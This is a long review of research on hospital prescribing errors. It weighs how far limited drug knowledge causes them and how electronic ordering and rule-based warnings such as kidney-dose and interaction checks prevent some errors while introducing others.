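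In 17 of the 21 incidents, the interns said they did not know the dose, had never prescribed the drug, or had never had to adjust it. Eight of the 14 interns had received no training in prescribing as students. In ten incidents a senior doctor had directed the prescribing, but the intern had to work out details such as the route, dose and frequency, and allow for kidney function. One intern described being told to "put them on Abs" (antibiotics) and having to ask which drug, what dose and for how long.

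Coombes and colleagues also separated errors in new orders from errors in rewriting existing ones. Lack of drug knowledge contributed to only one of the rewriting errors, which came from busy wards, badly designed charts and the feeling that copying was a chore. One intern rewrote about ten charts in a sitting and put two patients' name stickers on each other's charts. Lack of knowledge mattered mainly in the 11 errors in new orders, but even if it contributed to all of them, it played a part in at most 12 of the 21 errors.

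*Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors*, the Scottish PROTECT study, reports the largest set of interviews about recent errors. Its pharmacists checked 44,726 ordered medicines in eight hospitals over 14 months, and the researchers interviewed 40 first- and second-year doctors about 100 errors. They classed 30 as slips, 11 as lapses, 18 as mistakes and 6 as violations. They could not classify the other 35, mostly because the doctor gave too little detail or another prescriber had made the original error.

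Slips look more common than mistakes in these figures, but 16 of the 100 errors came from a single doctor who had prescribed one patient's whole list of drugs for another patient. If the team counted those as 16 slips, which seems likely, the other interviews produced 14 slips and 18 mistakes. A questionnaire that 548 doctors returned does not have this problem. Of the 397 errors that the team could classify, 222 were slips and 111 (28%) were mistakes. PROTECT did not divide mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based, so knowledge-based mistakes could account for at most 28% of these errors. The doctors, who could choose several causes, blamed lack of knowledge or experience for 25% of their errors and tiredness or stress for 46%.

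For *Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital* (2023), Bonella, Alves and colleagues interviewed 34 junior doctors, who recalled 105 errors made by themselves or colleagues. Slips were the most common cause and violations came second, ahead of knowledge-based mistakes. The hospital's software let doctors copy the previous day's orders only until 11 in the morning, so doctors with thirty patients copied first and meant to check later. One patient went 48 hours without aspirin and clopidogrel, two drugs that prevent clots, because the copied list omitted them. In the interviews, doctors described copying first as a way to get the work done on time, and none described it as breaking a rule.

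The doctors lacked knowledge, especially about how to dilute injections, and mentioned this 13 times as a contributing condition. They mentioned overwork 21 times and time pressure 16 times.

Alanazi and colleagues tested whether limited knowledge matters more with high-risk medicines, such as insulin, opioids and drugs that slow clotting. They reanalysed interviews from three earlier British studies and found 108 errors, 39 of them with high-risk medicines. An error could involve more than one kind of failure.

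| Kind of failure | High-risk medicines | Other medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based mistake | 10 (23%) | 17 (23%) |
| Rule-based mistake | 14 (32%) | 26 (35%) |
| Slip | 5 (11%) | 14 (19%) |
| Lapse | 10 (23%) | 9 (12%) |
| Communication error | 5 (11%) | 2 (3%) |
| Violation | 0 | 6 (8%) |
| All | 44 | 74 |

The share of knowledge-based mistakes is the same in both columns. Violations appeared only with the ordinary medicines, and the researchers were worried that interviewees thought of these as safe to prescribe. The numbers are small and come from doctors who volunteered, so they can't show how often each kind of failure happens on the wards, but they don't suggest that lack of knowledge causes a larger share of errors with dangerous drugs than with others.

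### Why the shares differ

| Source | Errors | Who named the cause | Share linked to knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leape and colleagues | 130 ordering errors that did or could have done harm | Panel, after interviews | 36% drug, 24% patient |
| Lesar and colleagues | 696 potentially harmful errors | Physician and two pharmacists, afterwards | 30% drug, 29% patient |
| Nichols and colleagues | 18 prescribing errors | Researchers, from interviews | 44% |
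| PROTECT questionnaire | 397 errors of any severity | Researchers, from doctors' accounts | At most 28% |
| Alanazi and colleagues | 118 failures behind 108 errors | Researchers, from interviews | 23% |
| Coombes and colleagues | 21 potentially harmful errors | Researchers, from interviews | At most 57%, always with other causes |

Studies disagree partly because they count causes differently. If a panel must choose one cause per error, an error attributed to limited knowledge cannot also be attributed to tiredness. Researchers who list every contributing factor will find limited knowledge in many more errors, but will rarely find it to be the only cause. Coombes and colleagues and the Boston panel could therefore have reached their different conclusions from the same 21 incidents.

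The share of errors attributed to limited knowledge also depends on which errors a study counts. In PROTECT's count on the wards, 28.6% of errors were omitted medicines and 15.7% were incomplete orders, and a doctor rarely needs more pharmacology to avoid either. The Boston team left out errors that could not have hurt anyone, which removes many of these and raises the share of wrong doses and wrong drugs. But Dean and colleagues also counted only potentially serious errors and found mostly slips and failures to apply rules, so the choice of errors can't fully explain why the studies differ.

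The rest probably comes from who judged the errors. An expert reviewing a double dose of enoxaparin in a patient with failing kidneys can see what knowledge would have prevented it, and can easily conclude that the doctor lacked it. Doctors can report what they knew, but they may find it less embarrassing to blame distraction than to admit ignorance. Coombes and colleagues suspected that interns shaped some answers to please. Doctors may also be unaware of gaps in their knowledge. Ten of the 15 doctors whom Nichols and colleagues interviewed did not know they had made an error until the researchers approached them.

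All of these problems also affect literature reviews. *The causes of and factors associated with prescribing errors* (2009) covers 16 studies of handwritten prescriptions, in which the most frequently cited immediate cause was inadequate knowledge of the drug or the patient. According to *Factors influencing in-hospital prescribing errors*, a summary on the US government's patient safety website PSNet, a 2023 review of 19 studies attributed most errors to the organisation. Neither review can give the percentage of errors that come from limited knowledge, because a cause that many studies mention may account for few errors.

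### Whether doctors who know more make fewer errors

Researchers can avoid the question of who judges the cause of each error by comparing the error rates of senior and junior doctors. If limited knowledge caused most errors, consultants should make far fewer than first-year doctors.

In PROTECT, error rates differed little between grades of doctor. Errors occurred in 7.4% of first-year doctors' orders, 8.6% of second-year doctors', 8.8% of orders by trainees beyond that stage, and 6.3% of consultants'. The rates differed more by type of hospital. In district general hospitals, first-year doctors had an error rate of 5.0% and consultants 5.1%. In teaching hospitals the figures were 9.4% and 8.4%, so a consultant in a teaching hospital was more likely to write a faulty order than a first-year doctor in a district hospital. Teaching hospitals still had 1.8 times the errors of district hospitals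 after the researchers allowed for the type of ward, the turnover of patients and the number of medicines, though their pharmacists may have looked harder for errors.

Errors also did not peak when doctors were newest. New doctors start in August, but errors were 63% more frequent in December than in August, and 33% more frequent in June, when the new doctors had been working for ten months.

If consultants made no errors from ignorance and were otherwise like first-year doctors, ignorance would explain the difference between the first-year doctors' error rate of 7.4% and the consultants' 6.3%, or about 15% of the first-year doctors' errors. The same calculation with the corrected figures from the English EQUIP study gives a little over 40%. Neither estimate is very reliable, because consultants also have gaps in their knowledge, particularly outside their specialty, and juniors' orders differ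 from theirs in the ways already described for EQUIP.

Time on the wards is also a poor measure of knowledge. Donker, Osmani and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of a summative national prescribing assessment and curriculum type*, report on new doctors from 11 medical schools in the Netherlands and Belgium who took a test at graduation and again six months and a year later. The test had 35 multiple-choice questions on medication safety and three cases that required a written treatment plan. Knowledge did not improve over the year, and skill in the written cases declined. Second-year doctors in Scotland may therefore be no safer than first-year ones because a year of work taught them little about drugs, so comparing the two groups does not show how much knowledge matters.

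One of the 11 schools required its students to take a national prescribing exam. Its graduates scored 77% on the knowledge questions at graduation, against 68% for graduates of the other schools, and were still ahead a year later, 77% to 71%. Scores on the written cases did not differ at graduation, but the school's graduates did better at six and twelve months. Every group's average was below the pass mark of 85%.

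The school may have taught pharmacology better in other ways, and the test used different questions from the same database as its exam. More important here, Donker and colleagues measured test scores, not errors in orders for real patients. Their results show that junior doctors have gaps in their knowledge and that graduates of a school with an exam had smaller ones. We don't know whether those graduates also harm fewer patients. On a ward, doctors can look things up, ask, or copy a senior's order, and most orders are easier than exam questions.

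### A defensible range, and what software could reach

Lack of knowledge about the drug is probably the main cause of between a quarter and just over a third of the errors that could injure a patient. The Boston panel put the share at 36%, and Lesar and colleagues put it at 30%. The interviews that Alanazi and colleagues reanalysed give 23% for all knowledge-based mistakes. Nichols and colleagues report a higher figure, but it depends on eight mistakes, some of which could count as rule-based. Adding errors in which the doctor lacked facts about the patient, or had them and did not use them, brings the total to about 60%. That is an upper limit, because it includes doctors who knew the rule and could have seen the test result. Limited knowledge must cause a smaller share of all prescribing errors, which include missing routes and forgotten home medicines.

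A software check that compares the enoxaparin dose with the clearance would flag Mrs Hall's order whatever had caused the error. Leape and colleagues made a similar point about their haloperidol case. Teaching one doctor the right dose for the elderly improves that doctor's use of one drug, but a computer that suggests doses while doctors write orders could prevent many of them from making the same error.

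Software can detect an overdose for a patient with failing kidneys, or a drug to which the patient is allergic, if the hospital has recorded the blood result and the allergy in a form that the software can read. In Lesar and colleagues' sample, errors involving failing kidneys or livers, or known allergies, made up 26% of the potentially harmful errors. Wrong dosage calculations, which a computer can do, made up another 11%. Leape and colleagues argued that better information systems could improve the seven weaknesses behind 78% of the errors in their study, but that figure includes errors by nurses and pharmacists, and improving a weakness would not necessarily prevent the errors it causes.

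Slips are harder to catch when the resulting order would be reasonable for another patient. Software can block an order for a gram of lorazepam because nobody should get that much. But one of the Brazilian doctors chose nitroprusside instead of nitroglycerin from an alphabetical list. Both drugs widen blood vessels and are right for some patients, so software can flag the choice only if someone has entered what the doctor was trying to treat.

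## What electronic ordering prevents and what it introduces

An electronic prescribing system can prevent errors even without showing warnings, because it limits how a doctor can write an order. It also makes new errors possible, such as picking the wrong line in a menu.

### How ordering on a screen changes the order

*Medication errors: a prospective cohort study* (Shulman, Singer and colleagues, 2005) examined an electronic ordering system without decision support at a London intensive care unit. The system rejected orders that lacked key details, and missing doses, units and frequencies became much rarer.

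Most systems also offer prewritten text, such as the order sentences that doctors at one Sydney hospital could accept or edit. A default is a value the system fills in unless the doctor changes it. An order set groups the orders for one situation, such as the drugs a child needs around an operation.

| Feature | Errors it can prevent | Errors it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | Unreadable names and doses | Typing slips |
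| Required fields | Missing dose, unit, route or frequency | A wrong choice from a drop-down list |
| Order sentences | Unusual doses, routes or frequencies | Picking the line above or below the right one |
| Defaults | Details left blank | Leaving a value that does not suit the patient |
| Order sets | Forgetting one drug of a standard treatment | Ordering a drug the patient already gets |

For Mrs Hall, an order sentence might help or do harm. If the list offers only the usual twice-daily dose, the doctor can order the overdose with one click. *Impact of computerized physician order entry on medication prescription errors* (Colpaert, Claus and colleagues, 2006) describes a better arrangement at an intensive care unit in Ghent, Belgium, where a doctor who chose a drug saw the usual prescription together with the schedules for patients with failing kidneys. The doctor still had to know that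 the patient's kidneys were failing, but no longer had to remember the adjusted schedule.

### Which errors a system should prevent

Bobb, Gleason and colleagues (2004), in *The Epidemiology of Prescribing Errors*, estimated how many errors an electronic ordering system could prevent at a 700-bed Chicago hospital that still used handwritten orders. For a week in early 2002, pharmacists saved every order they had to correct, and found errors in 1,111 of 17,808 orders (6.2%). The investigators rated an error "likely" to be preventable if basic features of an ordering system would have been enough, and "possibly" preventable if the system would also have needed to combine dosing rules with facts such as blood results.

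Of all the errors, 64% were rated as likely preventable, but most of these had no real potential for harm. Among the 342 errors that could have injured the patient or required extra monitoring, 30% were likely preventable, compared with about 80% of the rest.

| Type of error, among the 342 | Errors | Likely preventable | Possibly | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 134 | 20% | 52% | 28% |
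| Frequency | 69 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Drug name or formulation | 32 | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Known allergy | 22 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Duplicate order | 12 | 0% | 83% | 17% |
| All types | 342 | 30% | 46% | 24% |

Mrs Hall's overdose would probably be classed as "possibly preventable". The team's examples in that group include an order for the antibiotic amikacin, which a pharmacist changed because of the patient's age, weight and creatinine clearance.

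These ratings are opinions. When three investigators rated a sample again, any two agreed on preventability in 71% to 82% of cases. The method also could not count errors that a system would introduce. Bobb and colleagues thought a system might prevent 10 of the 12 duplicate orders, but duplicates have often become more common in hospitals that installed one.

### Early results in intensive care and chemotherapy

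The London team compared nine days of handwritten prescribing with 17 days of electronic prescribing spread over the 37 weeks after the switch. The error rate fell from 6.7% of orders to 4.8%, and kept falling as the months passed. But all three errors that could have killed or permanently harmed a patient came from the new system, though staff caught them. In one, a doctor using drop-down menus ordered 7 mg per kilogram of the opioid diamorphine instead of 7 mg, a potential 70-fold overdose.

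Shulman and colleagues concluded that the system had removed minor errors and introduced more serious ones. Only three of the more serious errors occurred, all in the electronic period, and that is too few to support the conclusion. Because 70% of the orders came from that period, all three would have fallen in it by chance about a third of the time. The software did cause one injury, however. A doctor ordered a first dose of phenytoin, a drug that stops seizures, but did not complete a step needed to activate the order. The system never prompted the nurse to give the drug, and the patient's seizures took longer to control.

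Results in Ghent were much better. For five weeks in 2004, eight of the unit's 22 beds used the electronic system and 14 used paper. An independent nurse assigned patients to beds at random, and the same doctors rotated between both. A pharmacist checked the orders for 80 patient-days in each group.

| Severity of the error | Paper (1,224 orders) | Screen (1,286 orders) |
|---|---|---|
| No potential for harm | 225 | 9 |
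| Potentially harmful, caught in time | 46 | 12 |
| Potentially harmful, not caught, no injury | 48 | 21 |
| Injured the patient | 12 | 2 |
| All errors | 331 (27.0%) | 44 (3.4%) |

This comparison is stronger than the London one because both groups were prescribing in the same weeks. The pharmacist could tell which system each order came from, but the panel that graded severity could not. Three quarters of the reduction was in harmless errors, though dangerous ones also fell. Among patients with kidney failure, errors that reached the patient and did or could have done harm fell from 35 to 12. The remaining errors included incomplete orders for low-molecular-weight heparins such as enoxaparin.

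Colpaert and colleagues credit Ghent's larger improvement to their templates, which were so complete that doctors rarely needed to adjust anything, and say that two of London's three worst errors could not have happened in their system. Ghent also had more room to improve, because its error rate on paper was four times London's. Part of that gap arose because the Ghent pharmacist counted abbreviated drug names as errors and the London pharmacist did not. In Ghent, duplicate orders and mistakes in ordering blood tests for drug levels were rare on paper but common among the errors made on screen.

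Chemotherapy suits prewritten orders particularly well because most patients follow a fixed schedule of drugs and doses. Srinivasamurthy, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)*, pooled eight before-and-after studies and found that the risk of an error was 81% lower with electronic ordering than before it (95% confidence interval 56% to 92%). However, the studies differed so much that the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect. In one large study the error rate fell only from 8.5% to 7.4%, and in another it rose from 12.5% to 14.6% because orders more often failed to match the treatment plan.

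In one of the eight studies, error rates were 30.6% with handwritten orders, then 12.6% with preprinted paper forms and 2.2% with electronic ordering. Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore came before the hospital had an electronic system. Much of the benefit of electronic ordering in chemotherapy may come from having someone write the order carefully in advance, which paper forms also allow.

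### The Sydney children's hospital trial

None of these studies compared wards before and after the switch while allowing for hospital-wide changes. Westbrook and colleagues did this at the Sydney children's hospital in 2016 with a stepped-wedge trial, in which wards switch to the new system one after another in random order. Each ward's results on paper can then be compared with its results on screen, and the wards still on paper show whether errors are changing for other reasons.

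The trial covered nine wards in eight groups over 11 weeks, but left out cancer and intensive care. Doctors had to complete training before using the system, which had order sentences, dose calculators, dose limits and alerts for drug interactions. The independent pharmacists who checked the orders reviewed a further random sample from the same wards a year later.

The table shows error rates as ratios to the rate on paper, so 1.05 means 5% more errors and 0.64 means 36% fewer.

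| Measure | First 70 days | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| All clinical errors | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Wrong dose | 1.22 | 0.79 |
| Wrong route | 1.65 | 0.44 |
| Wrong frequency | About the same | 0.47 |
| Duplicate order | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| Potential adverse drug events | 1.62 | 0.93 |
| Procedural errors | 0.65 | Not counted |

In the first 70 days of electronic ordering, procedural errors fell by 35%, as one would expect with legible text and required fields. Clinical errors did not change significantly, but errors that could have injured a child rose by 62% (95% confidence interval 28% to 104%).

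The exact size of that early rise is doubtful. A 62% rise in harmful errors and a 5% rise overall are hard to reconcile with the share of clinical errors graded as potentially harmful, which changed little between periods, at about 27%. The 62% comes from a model that adjusts for time and the children's ages, and those adjustments probably account for much of it. The ratios for individual error types also imply an overall rise larger than 5%, perhaps because the team had to use a different model for them. A rise is still believable, because doctors and nurses interviewed during the first weeks described trouble using the system and delays in giving drugs.

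A year later, clinical errors were 36% below the paper rate, and errors with high-risk drugs were 33% below it. This comparison is weaker than the trial because every ward had switched by then, leaving no paper wards to compare against. Westbrook and colleagues know of no other major safety programme at the hospital during that year, but cannot rule out other causes. Potential adverse drug events were only 7% below the paper rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The system seems to have prevented many errors in its first year without clearly reducing the dangerous ones.

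Staff also noticed a larger share of the errors. The records showed signs that staff had detected 9.3% of clinical errors with paper ordering, 15.4% in the first 70 days of electronic ordering and 17.3% a year later. Some of this increase may be due to electronic records preserving corrections better than paper charts do.

Panels of clinicians reviewed the cases of 172 children with potentially harmful errors from the trial period. They found evidence of actual harm in 21 children: 11 on paper charts and ten on the electronic system. The harm was minor in eight children, moderate in 12 and serious in one, and the panels were certain in only four cases that the error had caused it. Fifteen of the 21 cases involved dose errors. The panels did not review the one-year sample, so the trial can't show whether harm fell once staff were used to the system.

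Other studies of children have found similar problems with doses. In a US study summarised by AHRQ PSNet, fewer serious errors reached patients after the switch, but dosing errors and injuries from drugs did not fall. Of the 20 paediatric trials in a review reported in *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)*, 15 counted medication errors. Nine of these found significant reductions, four found reductions that could be due to chance, and two found small increases.

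### How the software causes errors

Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues followed the same hospital for four years to find errors that the software had helped to cause (*Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, 2024). Two pharmacists examined 1,315 potentially harmful errors, checked how the doctor had entered each order, and tried to reproduce the error in a test copy of the system. They judged that the software had contributed to 428 (33%) of the errors.

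| Time since the switch | Orders | Potentially harmful errors | Software contributed | Software errors per 100 orders | Other errors per 100 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 70 days | 15,844 | 744 | 233 (31%) | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| One year | 8,882 | 299 | 77 (26%) | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Four years | 10,596 | 272 | 118 (43%) | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The software's share of errors rose to 43% mainly because other errors had more than halved. The rate of software errors was lower after four years than at the start, but the difference could be due to chance. Raban and colleagues suggest that these errors persist because new junior doctors arrive every year and because the people who maintain the system rely on complaints and incident reports, which do not show which errors are most common.

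The most familiar of these errors is picking the wrong line in a menu. In *Understanding prescribing errors for system optimisation*, Raban, Merchant and colleagues (2024) point out that a doctor who orders a patch of the opioid fentanyl at the wrong strength may have clicked the wrong strength or failed to change a default, and that each cause needs a different remedy. A shorter menu helps with the first, and the team's earlier work at two adult hospitals found fewer wrong selections where menus had fewer options. Doctors can also make errors when editing a prewritten order. One changed an anti-sickness drug from an injection to a tablet but left in the instruction to infuse it over 15 minutes.

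Duplicate orders were the most common result of software errors. The pharmacists in the Sydney trial thought many came from doctors who corrected an order by typing a new one and forgot to stop the original. If Mrs Hall's doctor noticed the overdose and ordered 80 mg once a day, but left the first order active, Mrs Hall could get three injections a day instead of two. On paper, the doctor would probably have crossed out the old line while writing the new one. Duplicates also occur when two doctors have the same record open and one doesn't refresh the screen, or when an order set hides the list of drugs the patient is already taking.

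Some duplicate prescriptions came from using paper and electronic charts together. During the switch, staff had to copy every patient's paper chart into the system, and children who moved to a ward that had not yet switched went back to paper. Insulin doses that vary with blood sugar and some complex pain treatments stayed on paper throughout, so a doctor looking at one chart could miss a drug on the other. These errors fell sharply after the first weeks.

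In 2021 the team entered the 428 faulty orders into the current version of the system and found that it should prevent about a third of them if doctors use it as intended. Prefilled or highlighted choices accounted for most of these, and the system blocked only ten orders outright.

### Deaths in Pittsburgh

Counts of prescribing errors leave out the time it takes to enter an order, which matters most for patients who need drugs within minutes. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied children transferred from other hospitals to a Pittsburgh children's hospital that had installed a commercial ordering system on every ward in six days. In the 13 months before installation, 39 of 1,394 transferred children died (2.80%). In the five months after, 36 of 548 died (6.57%), compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate. After adjustment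 for other factors that affect survival, the odds of death were 3.28 times higher with the system (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

In an interview for *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006), Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, blamed delays for the higher mortality. An order that had taken seconds to write could need 10 to 20 clicks. While a pharmacist was working on one order, doctors could not enter another for the same child. Nurses used to take urgent drugs from a cabinet near the bed, but now had to wait for the order to go through the computer.

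A children's hospital in Seattle installed the same system and had no such rise. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared deaths in its intensive care unit in the 13 months before and the 13 months after installation. Across 2,533 admissions, the death rate fell from 4.22% to 3.46%, and among children transferred from elsewhere it fell from 9.6% to 6.29%, but either fall could be due to chance. Only 284 children had been transferred, too few to rule out a modest rise.

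Before Seattle introduced its system, leaders of the two hospitals worked together to identify what had gone wrong in Pittsburgh, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (2011). Seattle prepared order sets to make ordering faster, kept a way to get emergency drugs outside the system, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* reports that Pittsburgh later found the causes of the rise and reversed it.

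Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system*, also found hospital deaths unchanged among critically ill adults in Riyadh. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients* found no change in an emergency department, and raises the possibility that five months was too short for Pittsburgh's doctors to adapt. The early rise in potentially harmful errors in Sydney fits that idea.

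In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006), seven experts considered the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies "almost non-comparable" because their designs and the ways the hospitals introduced the system differed so much. The Pittsburgh study also compared five months with the system to the 13 months before it, so part of the rise in mortality may reflect seasonal differences in illness. Still, the rise was large, and Carcillo described a plausible way the system could have caused it. Most likely, the system as Pittsburgh first set it up delayed urgent treatment, and Seattle avoided this by preparing differently with the same software.

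Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in California reported the opposite result. Its hospital-wide death rate fell by 20% in the 18 months after the switch, equivalent to 36 fewer deaths (Friedman, 2010). The researchers acknowledged that other improvements in care may have contributed, and the margin of error ran from a 0.8% fall to a 40% fall. Electronic ordering probably explains only a small part of the fall. At the Sydney hospital, which is about the same size, the panels found only one child seriously harmed by a prescribing error in 11 weeks. Even allowing for the harm they missed and the wards the trial left out, it is hard to see how preventing such errors could save two children a month.

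## How a rule-based check decides to show a warning

Each rule in decision-support software describes a dangerous situation, such as a full dose of enoxaparin in a patient with failing kidneys. The software shows a warning when the order and the patient's record fit the description.

### One order and one rule

When Mrs Hall's doctor signs the order for 80 mg of enoxaparin twice a day, the software first converts it into codes. The doctor may have picked a brand name, but the rules refer to the ingredient, so the software looks up the ingredient. It stores the dose and the number of doses a day as separate values. It then fetches Mrs Hall's weight and blood results and searches the drug knowledge base, the store of drug facts and rules, for entries on enoxaparin. A simplified rule, invented here to match the dosing advice given earlier, could look like this:

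```
RULE: enoxaparin and kidney function
  clearance  = latest creatinine clearance, if under 48 hours old
  daily dose = dose x times per day / weight
  if clearance or weight is missing:
      show nothing
  if clearance < 30 and daily dose > 1 mg per kg:
      grade = "major"
      if the hospital shows "major" warnings:
          show "Dose too high for kidney function"
```

Mrs Hall's daily dose is 80 mg × 2 ÷ 80 kg, or 2 mg per kilogram. Her clearance of 22 is below 30 and her dose is above 1 mg per kilogram, so the software compares the warning's severity grade with the hospital's cut-off. If the hospital shows major warnings, the doctor sees the message. If it shows only warnings about combinations that nobody should ever receive, the doctor sees nothing, even though the software has detected the error.

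An outdated or missing value in the record can prevent a warning. The usual formula for clearance includes the patient's weight, so if the record still holds a weight of 110 kg from an earlier admission, the software calculates a clearance of 30 and shows no warning. It also shows nothing if Mrs Hall has just arrived and the laboratory has not finished her blood test. The hospital could have the software warn whenever a result is missing, but doctors would then see a warning for many newly admitted patients who need enoxaparin.

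The rule can also be too strict. Enoxaparin comes in prefilled syringes, so a doctor could sensibly give one 80 mg syringe a day to a 78 kg patient with failing kidneys. The rule would flag this dose because it is 1.03 mg per kilogram. Suppliers therefore let each hospital choose how far above the recommended dose an order must be before the software warns, as Co, Strasberg and colleagues explain in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (2026). Hospitals can also set the minimum severity for interaction warnings and switch off duplicate warnings for particular classes of drug.

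A hospital can turn a warning into a hard stop, which blocks the order unless the doctor takes a further step, such as calling the pharmacy. The Leapfrog Group, an American nonprofit that rates hospitals on safety, recommends hard stops only for the few orders that are never justified (*Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool*, 2025). One example is an order to inject the cancer drug vincristine into the fluid around the spine, an error that has killed patients.

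### What each kind of check needs

Most of the examples in this table come from the Leapfrog guidance.

| Check | Patient data needed | Example of a dangerous order | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | Allergy list | Penicillin for a patient allergic to it | The entry is old, or records a side effect |
| Drug interaction | Current drugs | The cholesterol drug simvastatin with the antifungal itraconazole | The rule ignores dose and timing |
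| Duplicate | Current drugs | Two similar painkillers, ibuprofen and naproxen | The doctor is replacing one with the other |
| Dose range | Often none | Ten times the normal dose of the heart drug digoxin | The dose is normal but too high for this patient |
| Kidney function | Recent blood result, age, weight | The antibiotic nitrofurantoin in severe kidney failure | The result is missing or old |
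| Laboratory result | Latest results | Potassium for a patient who already has too much | The result arrives after the order |
| Condition | Coded diagnoses | The heart drug propranolol for a patient with asthma | The diagnosis is missing or out of date |

Allergy checks use the patient's allergy list, which nearly every hospital keeps, but the list can be a poor guide to which drugs a patient can tolerate. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, saw in 2023. The prescriber had ordered the same drug that was on the patient's allergy list in only 9.7% of the alerts. The rest concerned a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the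 drug, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded.

In about a third of the overridden alerts with a classified reaction, the reaction was one that the immune system does not cause, such as nausea, rather than an allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts. Their data do not fully support this, because they inferred from the administration records that patients had tolerated the drug, without checking what happened after each dose.

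Interaction checks usually match pairs of drugs, although the danger often depends on the dose. According to the Leapfrog guidance, a patient taking the antidepressant citalopram with omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, should get no more than 20 mg of citalopram a day. A rule that contains only the two names will show the same warning at 10 mg as at 40 mg. Other pairs are safe if the patient takes them some hours apart. Coleman and colleagues note that a warning about heavy sedation from an opioid and a benzodiazepine is pointless when the patient is under anaesthetic. Rules about pairs also miss the combined effect of three or more drugs, as *Development and pilot testing of PHARAO* (2017) points out.

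To check for duplicates, the software needs data showing that ibuprofen and Motrin are the same drug and that ibuprofen and naproxen belong to the same class. Even with that data, it can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate choice, such as regular morphine with extra doses for sudden pain.

A simple dose check needs no patient data, because ten times the normal dose of digoxin is wrong for anyone. Mrs Hall's order would pass this check. Checks that use kidney function and laboratory results would catch more errors like hers, but many run only when the doctor signs the order. If a patient's potassium rises two days later, the doctor gets a warning only if the software runs the rule again when the new result arrives.

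Checks against the patient's condition depend on someone entering each diagnosis as a code and removing it when it no longer applies. Co and colleagues report that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status accurate in the record, so warnings about drugs that harm a fetus often do not appear. Outdated diagnoses can also cause warnings that should not appear. *Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* (Qin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital in Chengdu, China, whose software used the diagnosis from admission. A patient admitted with stomach bleeding would still trigger warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers after the bleeding had stopped.

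### Where the rules come from

Hospitals write few of these rules themselves. Most American hospitals buy a drug knowledge base from a specialist company and connect it to their prescribing system. Coleman and colleagues report that all Dutch systems use a national database, the G-Standaard. Most electronic records in Sweden and Finland use an interaction database called Sfinx.

Drug interaction references differ in which drug pairs they list as interacting. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compared the *British National Formulary* (BNF), the French medicines agency's *Thesaurus* and the American commercial database Micromedex. Together the three listed 121,351 interacting pairs, but only 6,970 (5.7%) appeared in all three, and 78% appeared in just one.

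Some of this disagreement arises because the sources cover different drugs. Micromedex includes almost twice as many ingredients as either of the others. But even among drugs that all three covered, Kontsioti and colleagues found that just 15.6% of 44,719 pairs appeared in all three. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* (2024), a Swiss comparison of three databases, found similar disagreement for six drugs that slow clotting. Of 2,496 interactions, 13.2% were in all three databases and 63.8% were in only one.

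The sources also grade the same interaction differently. Of the 6,970 pairs that all three listed, the BNF rated 43% as critical, the *Thesaurus* 52% and Micromedex 82%. The BNF classed the combination of the antidepressant paroxetine and the painkiller tramadol as severe, but the French agency kept it in its lowest category until 2020.

Newer comparisons still find disagreement about severity. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026) reports that Micromedex rated 61% of 107 interactions as major, Drugs.com 22% and Lexicomp 16%. In *Potential drug-drug interaction risks of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in outpatients* (2026), Micromedex and Lexicomp's interaction checker gave the same severity to only five of 32 antidepressant interactions that both listed. If a hospital shows only "major" warnings, the number shown would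 therefore depend heavily on its supplier.

The label "major" does not always mean the same thing in different drug interaction databases. Many databases grade an interaction by how easily a doctor can manage it, not by how bad the outcome could be, according to *Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients* (2019). Taking the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic levofloxacin can cause dangerous bleeding, but a doctor can usually manage the risk with extra blood tests, so the grade depends on which of these the scale measures. Databases also draw on different sources and accept different levels of risk, according to *An Assessment of Different Decision Support Software* (2024).

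Suppliers have a reason to include doubtful interactions. A company that leaves one out may be sued if a patient is harmed, while the burden of an unnecessary warning falls on the doctor who reads it. Kontsioti and colleagues suggest that commercial databases may be overinclusive for this reason. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* (2013) also describes knowledge bases as having overly sensitive rules that cause too many alerts.

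But legal caution can't be the whole explanation. For the drugs that all three sources covered, the BNF, which is not commercial, had the most interactions found in neither of the others, 34% of all the pairs compared with 13% for Micromedex. Micromedex's caution shows more clearly in its grades than in the length of its list. Long lists are also hard to avoid. Sfinx was meant from the start to include only pairs that deserved a warning, and it still contains more than 20,000.

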